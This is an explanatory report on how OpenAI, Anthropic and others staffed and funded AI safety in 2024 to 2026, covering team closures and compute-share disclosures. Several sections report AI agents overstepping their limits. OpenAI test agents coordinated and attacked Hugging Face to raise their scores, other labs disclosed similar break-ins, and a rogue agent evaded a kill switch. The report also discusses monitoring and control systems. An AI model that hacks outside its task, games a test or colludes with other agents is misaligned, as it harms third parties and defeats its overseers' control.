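*Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), an article on the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, reports that Musk answered the criticism by saying that everyone's job is safety. Microsoft and Meta had offered milder versions of the same idea when they moved safety staff into product groups. Shared responsibility can work if product staff know what to look for and have time to look for it, but X's safety staff could have used a dedicated team to contact.

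xAI has published some policy. It issued a draft risk management framework in February 2025 and a formal one that August, with numerical thresholds for a few critical risks and a statement about shutting a system down until it has a more targeted response. The Future of Life Institute found no technical safety papers by the company on extreme risks and "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". In the December 2025 survey, when the institute asked whether it had a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial, xAI answered no.

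### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

In its survey, the institute asks each company to list its technical safety teams, distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. It gives RLHF, jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers as examples of product safety, and interpretability as an example of forward-looking research.

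Five of the nine companies in the 2026 edition returned the survey, and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Of those five, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or projects but gave no staff numbers, and Google DeepMind's answer appears blank. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure. The institute doesn't cover Microsoft.

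| Company | Latest dated headcount | Teams named in the 2026 survey | Papers on extreme risks, 2025 | Papers on extreme risks, January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None given | Alignment science, interpretability, Frontier Red Team, safeguards | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 30–50, August 2024 | None | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | None given | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | 1 | 3 |
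| Microsoft | About 7, October 2022; team closed March 2023 | Not surveyed | Not counted | Not counted |
| xAI | 2 or 3, most of 2025 | No response | 0 | 0 |

The paper counts extend a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch. They include work on misuse and misalignment but exclude hallucinations and model cards, so they omit most product safety work. Google DeepMind published almost as many papers in the first five months of 2026 as in all of 2025. This is consistent with a growing team, but the company might also have released work it had been holding back.

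Z.ai's answers show why a safety headcount is hard to interpret without knowing which teams it includes. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, the company reported 20 to 30 technical staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. In the 2026 edition, it reported "10+" for a single Safety Center that works on immediate product safety. Leaving out post-training teams, which typically run methods such as RLHF, could account for the whole drop, so Z.ai may not have lost any safety researchers.

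## OpenAI's safety reorganisations, 2024 to 2026

Since closing the Superalignment team in May 2024, OpenAI has disbanded two smaller teams, put its other safety teams under a research executive and, according to the Financial Times, broken up the team that tested its models for catastrophic risks. It has usually moved the staff to other jobs in the company. They may well have continued the same work there, but OpenAI hasn't published the headcounts or compute figures needed to check.

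At the end of 2023, OpenAI's safety work was divided fairly clearly among three groups. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) reports that the company stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety after Dave Willner stepped down, and replaced his division with these groups. Safety Systems would handle the safe deployment of models, Superalignment would work on systems smarter than people, and Preparedness would assess the risks of the company's largest models. By August 2026, Superalignment was gone, Safety Systems reported to the research side of the company, and OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether Preparedness still existed.

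### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety, meaning ways to keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, and that only about 16 remained. Besides Sutskever and Leike, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names eight who had left, including Collin Burns, first author of the weak-to-strong paper, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder.

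Kokotajlo had been gone from OpenAI for four months, so he must have learned some of this from friends who were still there, and he decided whom to include in his count. He also seems to have followed one group of people over time. If so, his count would not distinguish a company that lost 14 researchers and hired 14 others from one that lost 14 and hired nobody. OpenAI told Fortune it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but in the passages Goldman quotes it neither confirmed nor disputed his number.

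He attributed the departures to people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, rather than to layoffs. He also complained of a "chilling effect" on research into AGI's risks, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what researchers could publish. If he was right, OpenAI's paper counts could have fallen even where the research continued. He added that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so closing the team did not end all of its research.

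Schulman's exit shows another limit of the count, because a researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic is not necessarily lost to alignment research. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that he had led alignment at OpenAI and left for Anthropic in August 2024. In February 2025 he joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Murati. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead until November 2024, also went there.

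Goldman reports that Andrew Ng (a cofounder of Google Brain), Fei-Fei Li (of Stanford) and Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief scientist) thought AGI was decades away and the fear of it overhyped. On that view, OpenAI was right to spend its money on things other than AGI safety. But Goldman also notes that AGI safety researchers came up with some of the most effective ways of controlling present chatbots. RLHF is one example. A company that lets such researchers go might not notice the effect on its products for years.

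### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, the senior figure on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, and the team closed. Brundage said that part of the team's work would pass to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist (Fortune, 2024), but did not specify where the other staff would go. The reports do not include a headcount.

The team's job was to help make sure the world was prepared for AGI, which is neither product safety nor long-term alignment research. It can't have needed many chips, so its closure is little evidence of how OpenAI divided its compute. But the closure did remove a group that OpenAI paid to ask whether the company and everyone else were ready for AGI. Fortune adds that Brundage wasn't the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research he wanted to publish. Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-authoring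 a paper that was implicitly critical of the company.

TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Brundage wrote of "gaps" when he left. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, then left too, citing the company's culture and her ability to do safety work there. In 2026 she testified that she had heard at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would close, though she may have meant AGI Readiness.

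Sam Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead Mission Alignment, a new team at OpenAI. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team, transferred its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam the company's "chief futurist".

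OpenAI still had people working on technical alignment after it disbanded its mission alignment team. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quotes the company's Alignment Research blog and a job advertisement for a separate Alignment team. The disbanded team had seven people and promoted OpenAI's mission, so it can't have been the main part of the company's alignment research. Several reports nevertheless made the change sound like a second Superalignment closure, probably because the team's name misled reporters. TechCrunch described the team as the company's internal unit for alignment, and Gizmodo thought it seemed to be the successor to Superalignment. The TechCrunch article also includes OpenAI's confirmation that the team's members had new roles.

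Achiam resigned in early July 2026, about five months after getting his new title.

Other companies were losing such people too. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior figures who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week that February. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril".

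### The July 2026 merger

On 10 July 2026 WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation meant to integrate safety with research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Her title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, temporarily replaced Heidecke and reported to Glaese. WIRED did not report how many staff changed managers.

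According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021, succeeded Weng in 2024, and worked on a mix of model alignment, rule-based rewards for training models, and evaluations of potentially dangerous capabilities. Stan counts the move into research as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

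Chen wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and the time between releases had shrunk. This is a good reason to move safety staff closer to the people training the models, but it concerns products. More frequent releases require more pre-release checks so, by Chen's explanation, the merger would probably draw attention towards product safety and dangerous-capability evaluation.

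On the other hand, the merger, taken at face value, put OpenAI's head of alignment in charge of its product safety teams. How the merged group divides its time will depend largely on what Chen holds Glaese responsible for. If that is mainly a safe release every few weeks, research that takes several years will have trouble competing for time.

AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* argues that the reporting line matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left, which it puts at five or six in two years. Jain reports to Glaese, and Glaese reports to Chen, whose division makes the models that Jain's staff have to check. The concern is fair, but OpenAI also has overseers outside this line, including a board-level Safety and Security Committee.

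More people left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams and left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left in August after less than a year. It also mentions a WIRED report of a messy reorganisation among the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models. Axios attributes the wider turnover, which included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, to strategy before a stock market listing. Brockman publicly described the changes as a shift in corporate focus, while an unnamed source said underperforming leaders were overdue to be cleared out. That may be true of the business executives, but Axios gives no evidence that it applies to the safety staff.

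### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team had already changed leaders several times. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023 and moved to a different research role the next year, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led it later and left the job in 2025 to become what he called an intern on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI told Obsolete that Candela had helped prepare the new version of the company's rules on catastrophic risk and would probably stay involved in some way. Dylan Scandinaro did not take over until February 2026, according to famesystems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026).

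In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team at the end of July, weeks after models OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The newspaper said the team's duties passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that nobody appears to have lost a job, but that no single team now "holds the whole picture".

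CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Brockman defended the change. He said that the company's technical advances called for "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". A source told the newspaper that staff felt a "bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company wasn't focused enough.

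OpenAI then disputed the report itself. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, where Constantin writes. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin added this response to the article on 18 August and admitted that the site should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

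In both accounts, senior people are responsible for separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people, and any staff they have, still form a team. OpenAI's statement doesn't give the team's size, name its head or specify whether the subject leaders work mainly on preparedness or do it alongside jobs in other groups. Both descriptions could be honest if the staff kept the same jobs but lost their common manager.

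Losing a common view would matter most for risks that span several subjects. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and hacks another company raises questions about both its hacking skills and its willingness to go beyond its task. If the cyber lead assesses the first and nobody is responsible for the second, each report could look acceptable by itself. According to OpenAI, Jain is responsible for combining the reports, in addition to running the company's other safety work.

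OpenAI called Jain its "head of safety" in that statement, without the word "interim". Its list of safety posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 has no title announcing a new structure for Preparedness, so the dispute seems unchanged since August.

### Long-term work by OpenAI's own account

For The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, reporters asked to speak with OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, which concerns the survival of humanity. According to Tech Brew, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the reporters that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

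The first remark is poor evidence about what researchers were doing. OpenAI had an alignment team and wrote on its research blog about avoiding catastrophic behaviour and keeping systems controllable, so the representative may not have recognised the phrase. The remark is better evidence of a change in what the company advertises. In 2023 the same question would have been easy to answer, because OpenAI had just announced a team for it.

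Altman also said that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* attributes the departures to this. The mismatch may explain why some people found him hard to work for, but it can't explain exits from Anthropic and xAI. The New Yorker's own figure for the Superalignment team's compute gives a more concrete reason for its researchers to have left.

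OpenAI's tax filings are public and signed by Altman. American nonprofits must describe their mission in a yearly return, and Willison (2026) explains that the tax authority can use the answer to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, omitting the words "safely" and "safe" and the clause about financial return. Fortune (2026) reports that Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, first noticed the change and found it worrying.

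The change of wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's charter already described the goal as AGI that benefits all of humanity. Elsewhere in the 2024 return, OpenAI also explains that it created the Safety and Security Committee because of the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The removal of the clause about financial return is probably more revealing about commercial pressure.

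The returns also list each year's accomplishments, which are more relevant to long-term research. The 2023 list includes the GPT-4 technical report, the Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for testing and containing catastrophic risks), descriptions of new models' risks, tests by outside experts, and evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It doesn't include the Superalignment team or its compute, although OpenAI announced both that year. Altman signed the return in November 2024, six months after the team closed, which might explain the omission.

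The 2024 return lists three items under "ongoing alignment and safety research": deliberative alignment, which teaches reasoning models the text of the safety rules they are supposed to follow, and two papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its flaws. All three improve models that OpenAI was already building or selling. Some of the work might carry over to much more capable systems, but none of it is about supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors.

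The OpenAI nonprofit's tax returns don't show how much OpenAI spends on safety. For 2024, the nonprofit reported one employee and $7.6 million in grants, up from $2.6 million the year before. The grants funded economic programmes as well as alignment and safety research, and the return's summary doesn't break down the total.

David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, left in autumn 2026 after more than three years at the company. He criticised its method more than its budget. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI fixes problems only once they emerge, and cited the Hugging Face attack and a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment: releasing systems step by step and learning from what goes wrong.

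Correcting mistakes after they happen is a reasonable way to run product safety. If a chatbot gives a teenager bad advice, the company can fix the problem for later conversations, though this may not help that teenager. The method fails when the first mistake can't be undone, and Robinson thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI would be such a mistake. He wants developers to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where engineers plan for several things failing at once, and says that AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor". He describes a company using a product-safety method on a long-term problem. He also thought he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but that the pace inside OpenAI made this nearly impossible.

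### Protections for users

Meanwhile, OpenAI was expanding its visible safety work. Its *Safety* page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November 2026. On 8 October the company described its work against "false front" operations that use AI. On 30 October it published a community safety report, labelled an update on violence prevention, with new protections for teenagers. Four other posts cover an updated Model Spec (the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave), standards for broad access, and the safety of newly released models.

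Two of the nine posts are closer to alignment. One explains how OpenAI detects misalignment in its frontier models, and the other, from 9 November, introduces Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Control Room may be a response to failures like the one Robinson described, in which case it addresses his complaint but is also an example of it. The ninth post announces a product, GPT-6 Cyber, and advertises "aligned cybersecurity agents", so a word once used mostly by OpenAI's long-term researchers now appears in its marketing.

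The ratio of six posts to two is a poor measure of effort, partly because it covers only five weeks. Counting announcements probably overstates product safety work, since parents can't use a protection they have never heard of, whereas counting papers tends to overstate research. Some of the posts also cover both, because the safety documents for new models usually include tests for dangerous capabilities.

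OpenAI has continued its product safety work while merging and closing teams. The new protections don't show that it took resources from long-term research to build them, and the reorganisations also affected the staff nearest to users, including Heidecke's group, which did much of the work on released models, and Bakalar, who was head of ethics. The protections can't have been purely a sales effort, because restricting what teenagers can do with a chatbot presumably reduces its use.

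### Safety staff inside research teams, or a team of their own

Chen's point about faster releases strengthens Meta's argument for embedding safety staff. A separate team can test a finished model and ask for a filter, but only someone on the training team can change how the model learns. Embedded researchers may also be able to run experiments on the host team's compute allocation instead of asking for more, as the Superalignment team had to. RLHF is a helpful precedent because it began with alignment researchers and had its largest effect after product teams adopted it.

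One argument for a separate safety team is that launch deadlines draw researchers away from long-term work. A safety researcher on a launch team will understandably help when a launch is due that week, while research into systems that don't exist yet has no such deadline. Another argument is that an embedded tester who wants to delay a model may have nobody to turn to if the manager disagrees.

A separate safety team is also easier for outsiders to monitor. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a name, two known leaders and a public promise, so reporters could discover in 2024 that the company had under-resourced and closed it. If those 25 people had been spread over ten research groups from the start, outsiders would have found a similar lack of resources much harder to notice.

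The Superalignment team, however, had no protected budget despite being separate. Its separation also made it easy to close, and OpenAI did so within days of its leaders' resignations. A company could embed its alignment researchers in other teams and still reserve a fixed share of compute that only they can use. That might protect their work better than a separate team with a quarterly compute allocation.

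The best arrangement probably depends on the type of work. Deliberative alignment is a way of training models, so the people doing it should work alongside those who train them. Tests that could stop a release are better run by staff who aren't responsible for the release date. Long-term research mainly needs a budget that managers can't divert when a launch runs late. Since July 2026, OpenAI has put all three under Glaese, which suits deliberative alignment best.

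### Telling a merger from a cut

A company could split a safety team of 30 researchers among its model teams and truthfully say that it kept everyone, while still cutting long-term research. If all 30 still had "safety" in their titles a year later but each spent three days a week on tests for upcoming launches, staffing for long-term research would have fallen from 30 full-time researchers to the equivalent of 12, a cut of 60%. But if the move also gave them five times as many chips, they might get more long-term research done than before, at least in the kinds of research that chips limit.

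Headcounts and the absence of layoffs therefore can't settle the question. Timesheets, or even a rough survey of how people divide their weeks, would be better evidence if the company used the same definitions before and after the change. So would figures for the compute that the transferred researchers used in each period and the share of their requests that managers refused. A list of the old team's projects, marked as continued, handed over or dropped, would be easy to produce and hard to fake, since the researchers would know if it was wrong.

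Researcher retention is weaker evidence because people leave for many reasons, but a merger that keeps the work going should keep most of the people who care about it. It would also help to know whether a safety lead under the new structure has ever delayed a launch against the research side's wishes. Without such a case, outsiders can't tell a company whose safety staff have real power from one whose safety staff never object.

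The public evidence on OpenAI covers very little of this.

| Change | People affected | Where the work went | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures of AGI safety staff, to August 2024 | About 14 of 30 | Some who stayed moved to similar projects | Turn towards products, limits on publishing |
| AGI Readiness closed, October 2024 | Not given | Part to the chief economist, the rest unspecified | Gaps in readiness for AGI |
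| Mission Alignment closed, early 2026 | 7 | Other teams | Loss of a team meant to uphold the mission |
| Safety teams placed under Glaese, July 2026 | Not given | Same work, new reporting line | Safety answers to the research division |
| Preparedness split by subject, end of July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Not given, no reported job losses | Subject leaders who report to Jain | No single team sees every risk |

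Mission Alignment is the only team for which there is both a precise headcount and a clear statement that everyone moved, but it had the least to do with product safety or alignment research. For the larger changes, even the number of people is unavailable, and OpenAI did not give it in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey.

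## Shares of compute and staff disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that they found a way to communicate and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the attack as the agents' own attempt to score higher on the test.

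Until then, people who asked what a company spent on controlling its AI were mostly asking about systems that didn't exist yet, but now the question concerned software already running on the companies' servers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists similar break-ins during tests, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and the company published its first compute figure of the year while explaining the pause. The breach is less clearly connected to Anthropic's figures. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* places them in the aftermath of the attack, but Anthropic presented them as a way for the public to follow the pace of AI development.

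### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. It counted alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This is the best compute figure any of these companies has published, because it specifies what counts as safety work, the total it is a share of and the dates it covers.

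The denominator is R&D compute only, so if R&D took half of Anthropic's chips that week, safety had about 3% of the total.

Anthropic called the 6% conservative because it had counted dual-purpose work, which might include much of RLHF, as capability work. If such work used a tenth of R&D compute, for example, counting half of it as safety would raise the share to 11%. Anthropic also cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on expert staff than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

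A single week is also a small sample. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a huge frontier model. Safety's share therefore probably depends on whether a big training run is under way. If a company has 100 units of R&D compute and uses 40 for a training run and 6 for safety, safety's share is 6%. When the run ends and those 40 units go to serving customers, the share rises to 10%, although the safety researchers have the same chips as before.

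The 6% probably reflects Anthropic's ordinary priorities before the summer's incidents changed them, which makes it a useful baseline. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, the day after the sample ended. Nine days later, Anthropic announced its own incidents after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, then paused some training and moved staff to security. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish these measures regularly, and a figure for a week in December would show whether the later changes affected how it allocates compute.

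Five days before Anthropic published the measurement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. This claim and the figure of six per cent of R&D compute can both be true, even though six per cent doesn't sound substantial. The efforts he lists include informing the public and arguing for regulation, which need very little compute, and safety could have a much larger share of the staff than of the compute. Anthropic has not disclosed the headcount needed to test this.

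Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable to the one to two per cent that former insiders gave for OpenAI's Superalignment team. That estimate covered a single team, whereas Anthropic counted safety work across the company, including evaluations of the kind that OpenAI gave to other groups. A comparison would need a figure for all of OpenAI's safety research in the same period, which OpenAI never published.

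### What the 12% refers to

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, which journalists have explained in three incompatible ways.

| Account | What the 12% means |
|---|---|
| Soni, Business Today, Infobae and Mint | Safety's share of the compute used for R&D that AI carries out |
| Ghaffary | The top of a range of 6% to 12% of computing resources that goes to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research |
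| EconoTimes | AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute |

The explanation in the top row is very likely correct. The four outlets are not independent sources, since they all worked from the same blog post, but it is unlikely that all four made the same mistake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) appeared five weeks after the others, and its error would be easy to make. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the 6% and then adds, "For AI-driven AI R&D, the share was about 12%." A reader who forgot the previous sentence could take "the share" to mean AI's share of the compute.

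Ghaffary's version fits the same numbers, since safety's share depends on who or what is doing the research. Anthropic also monitors its agents, but the work it counted as safety was alignment, interpretability and evaluations, so "safety monitoring" is the wrong name for it.

The two percentages together limit how much of Anthropic's R&D compute AI-driven work can have used. Call that fraction *a*, and call safety's share of the remaining R&D compute *h*. If AI-driven work is part of the R&D total, then

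$$0.06 = 0.12\,a + h\,(1-a)$$

AI-driven work can't have used more than about half of the compute, because safety's share of the rest can't be negative. If AI-driven work used a quarter of the compute, safety had 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest. If it used a tenth, safety had a little over 5% of the rest.

It is unclear why safety's share is twice as high in AI-driven work. Agents may be best at the small experiments involved in evaluations and interpretability, while people still launch the very large training runs. Anthropic may also have deliberately assigned its agents to safety work.

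Leike's 2023 plan for automated researchers favours alignment only if alignment gets about as much of their help as other work does. At Anthropic in July, safety received 12% of the compute used by AI-driven research, or about one unit for every seven used on everything else. Some of that other work was dual-purpose, but the split was still far from equal.

### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

OpenAI's figure is a month older and measures something different, the extra compute used for safety monitoring. The company introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. On 18 August OpenAI also said that it had stopped reinforcement-learning training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its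 new AI safety monitoring*, gives two reasons: the Hugging Face breach, and tests on 7 August of an unreleased model called Astra, after which OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own rules.

So the base is the monitored work. OpenAI's monitoring doesn't take a fifth of the company's compute, and it couldn't do so even if it covered everything. If the monitored work made up a fraction *c* of the company's compute before monitoring began, monitoring's share of the new total is

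$$\frac{0.2\,c}{1 + 0.2\,c}$$

The share is about 2% if a tenth of the company's compute is monitored, about 9% if half is, and just under 17% if all of it is. OpenAI gave the rate but not *c*, the fraction monitored, so the share could be anywhere in that range, though the phrase "riskiest work" suggests that the fraction is small.

OpenAI also said that it would not bill customers for the extra compute. That promise would make little sense if the system monitored only research inside the company, so it may also monitor some customer use. If so, part of the 20% is not R&D compute, and adding the 20% to a figure such as Anthropic's 6% would be a mistake.

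The 2026 figure matches the fifth of compute that OpenAI pledged in 2023, but it does not fulfil that pledge. The pledge was for research on aligning superintelligence, whereas the 2026 figure is extra compute added to risky work to check what present models do. This monitoring would count towards the pledge only under Altman's looser wording of 2024.

The monitoring surcharge grows with the company, unlike the pledge's fixed stock of compute, and might already be larger in absolute terms. If OpenAI's yearly compute started at S, the amount it had secured by July 2023, and tripled each year, it would use 27S in the year from July 2026. Monitoring a tenth of that would take 0.54S, while the whole four-year pledge came to 0.2S on its smallest reading and 0.8S on the largest reading that kept the stock fixed. If compute only doubled each year, monitoring would take 0.16S. These rough numbers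 depend on the assumed growth rate and share of compute monitored, but they suggest that OpenAI may now use about as much compute each year to monitor its models as it once promised over four years for aligning their successors.

Whether monitoring is a good substitute for alignment research depends on what one thinks the danger is. Monitoring catches an agent that is breaking into another company today, if the monitor can recognise what the agent is doing. It doesn't show researchers how to supervise a system that understands the monitor better than the monitor's designers do. But the records of misbehaviour that monitors collect are useful to alignment researchers, who in 2023 had to train misaligned models on purpose to get any.

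Anthropic has not published a compute figure for its own monitoring. Its online monitor checks agents' actions before they happen, usually within seconds, and stopped at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. A separate offline system reads the records afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags about 100,000 records a week for more automated review, and that the 50 or so most serious go to people. Because this safety work runs almost entirely on chips, headcount figures would barely reflect it.

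### Compute that OpenAI moved from training

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that 5% to 10% of compute had moved from training to safety. Of the 2026 figures, this one comes closest to showing whether a company took resources away from capabilities, but it is also the least well defined.

The percentage could refer to all of OpenAI's compute or only to its training compute. If training used half of the company's compute, 5% to 10% of training compute would be 2.5% to 5% of the total.

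Chen's figure is also for the change in safety's share of OpenAI's compute, not the total share. If safety had 2% before the move, a transfer of 5% to 10% of all compute would raise its share to between 7% and 12%, or 3.5 to 6 times as much. If it had 15%, the same transfer would be a smaller relative increase. Since OpenAI merged safety into research in July, "safety" in Chen's division has covered Heidecke's former staff, the alignment researchers and the people who test for dangerous capabilities. The compute could have gone to any of them or to the new monitoring system. If some went to the monitoring system, Chen's 5% to 10% and the 20% surcharge partly count the same compute.

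OpenAI had paused training anyway, which would have left chips free. A company gives up much less by lending those chips to safety work for a few weeks than by transferring them permanently, so the transfer would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities if it continued after training restarted.

### Engineers who changed jobs

Both companies slowed down that summer. Anthropic disclosed that it had moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who normally worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, took on safeguard and security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its usual work.

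The reassignment was therefore temporary. If the 150 engineers had stayed for six weeks, they would have contributed about 17 person-years of work, which 100 people who change jobs permanently contribute in about nine weeks. The work also went to security rather than alignment, and some of it went to reliability, which a company with paying customers needs in any case.

Constantin's article of 19 August reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company said it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents disclosed in late July. These statements seem to conflict, though Anthropic may have meant in August that it saw no reason for a general slowdown, which is compatible with a partial pause. Outsiders could not have known about the pause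 until the company disclosed it.

In a larger move, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would start pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by then (WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said no incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the step also pauses the general release of new advanced models, but notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months.

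Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives the staff figures. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its reinforcement-learning, pre-training and inference teams, to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, among them some of its senior technical leaders. (Inference is the running of a finished model, for customers or for staff.)

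These people came from the teams that make models more capable and serve them to customers, so they changed the kind of work they do. OpenAI's known staff changes in 2026 reorganised existing safety teams, and reports of them did not include the number of people who had newly taken up safety work.

It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's transfer benefits long-term alignment research, because Amodei grouped four kinds of work together. If the 100 people split evenly among the four, about 25 would go to alignment, as many as OpenAI's Superalignment team had when it closed. But the projects that Mathur describes lean towards security. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and begun to replace outside software with its own. The alignment projects include improving the data and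 training environments for the next model, and checking whether a new algorithm would make models harder to monitor before adopting it. This alignment work is useful, but it concerns a model due in a few months, whereas Leike's team was trying to prepare for systems several generations away.

Scripps News reports that the company has also adopted a rule to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones, to keep AI from improving its successors without human involvement.

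The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the assumption behind all this. He thinks Amodei must believe that "operational excellence" and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If that belief is right, a hundred good engineers fixing vulnerabilities and cleaning up training data are the right response. But if aligning a much more capable system takes scientific ideas that nobody has had yet, they will make Anthropic more secure without bringing it much closer to a solution, and six weeks is a short time to come up with those ideas.

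Amodei makes a different case for the delay, one that doesn't depend on how staff are divided. According to La Tercera's summary of his September essay, he thinks that models in 2023 were too limited for serious study of deception or loss of control, and that a year or two gained now would let researchers improve alignment, interpretability and evaluations. On this argument, a company can help safety by slowing capabilities even if it adds nobody to its safety teams. However, if a company postpones a large training run and uses the chips to serve customers, its R&D compute shrinks for a while, so safety's share of that compute rises whether or not safety researchers do more.

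### The disclosures side by side

The table groups the disclosures by the work that received the compute or staff. No two companies' shares have the same denominator, so the table can't be used to rank the companies.

| What the company disclosed | Out of what | When | Source | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
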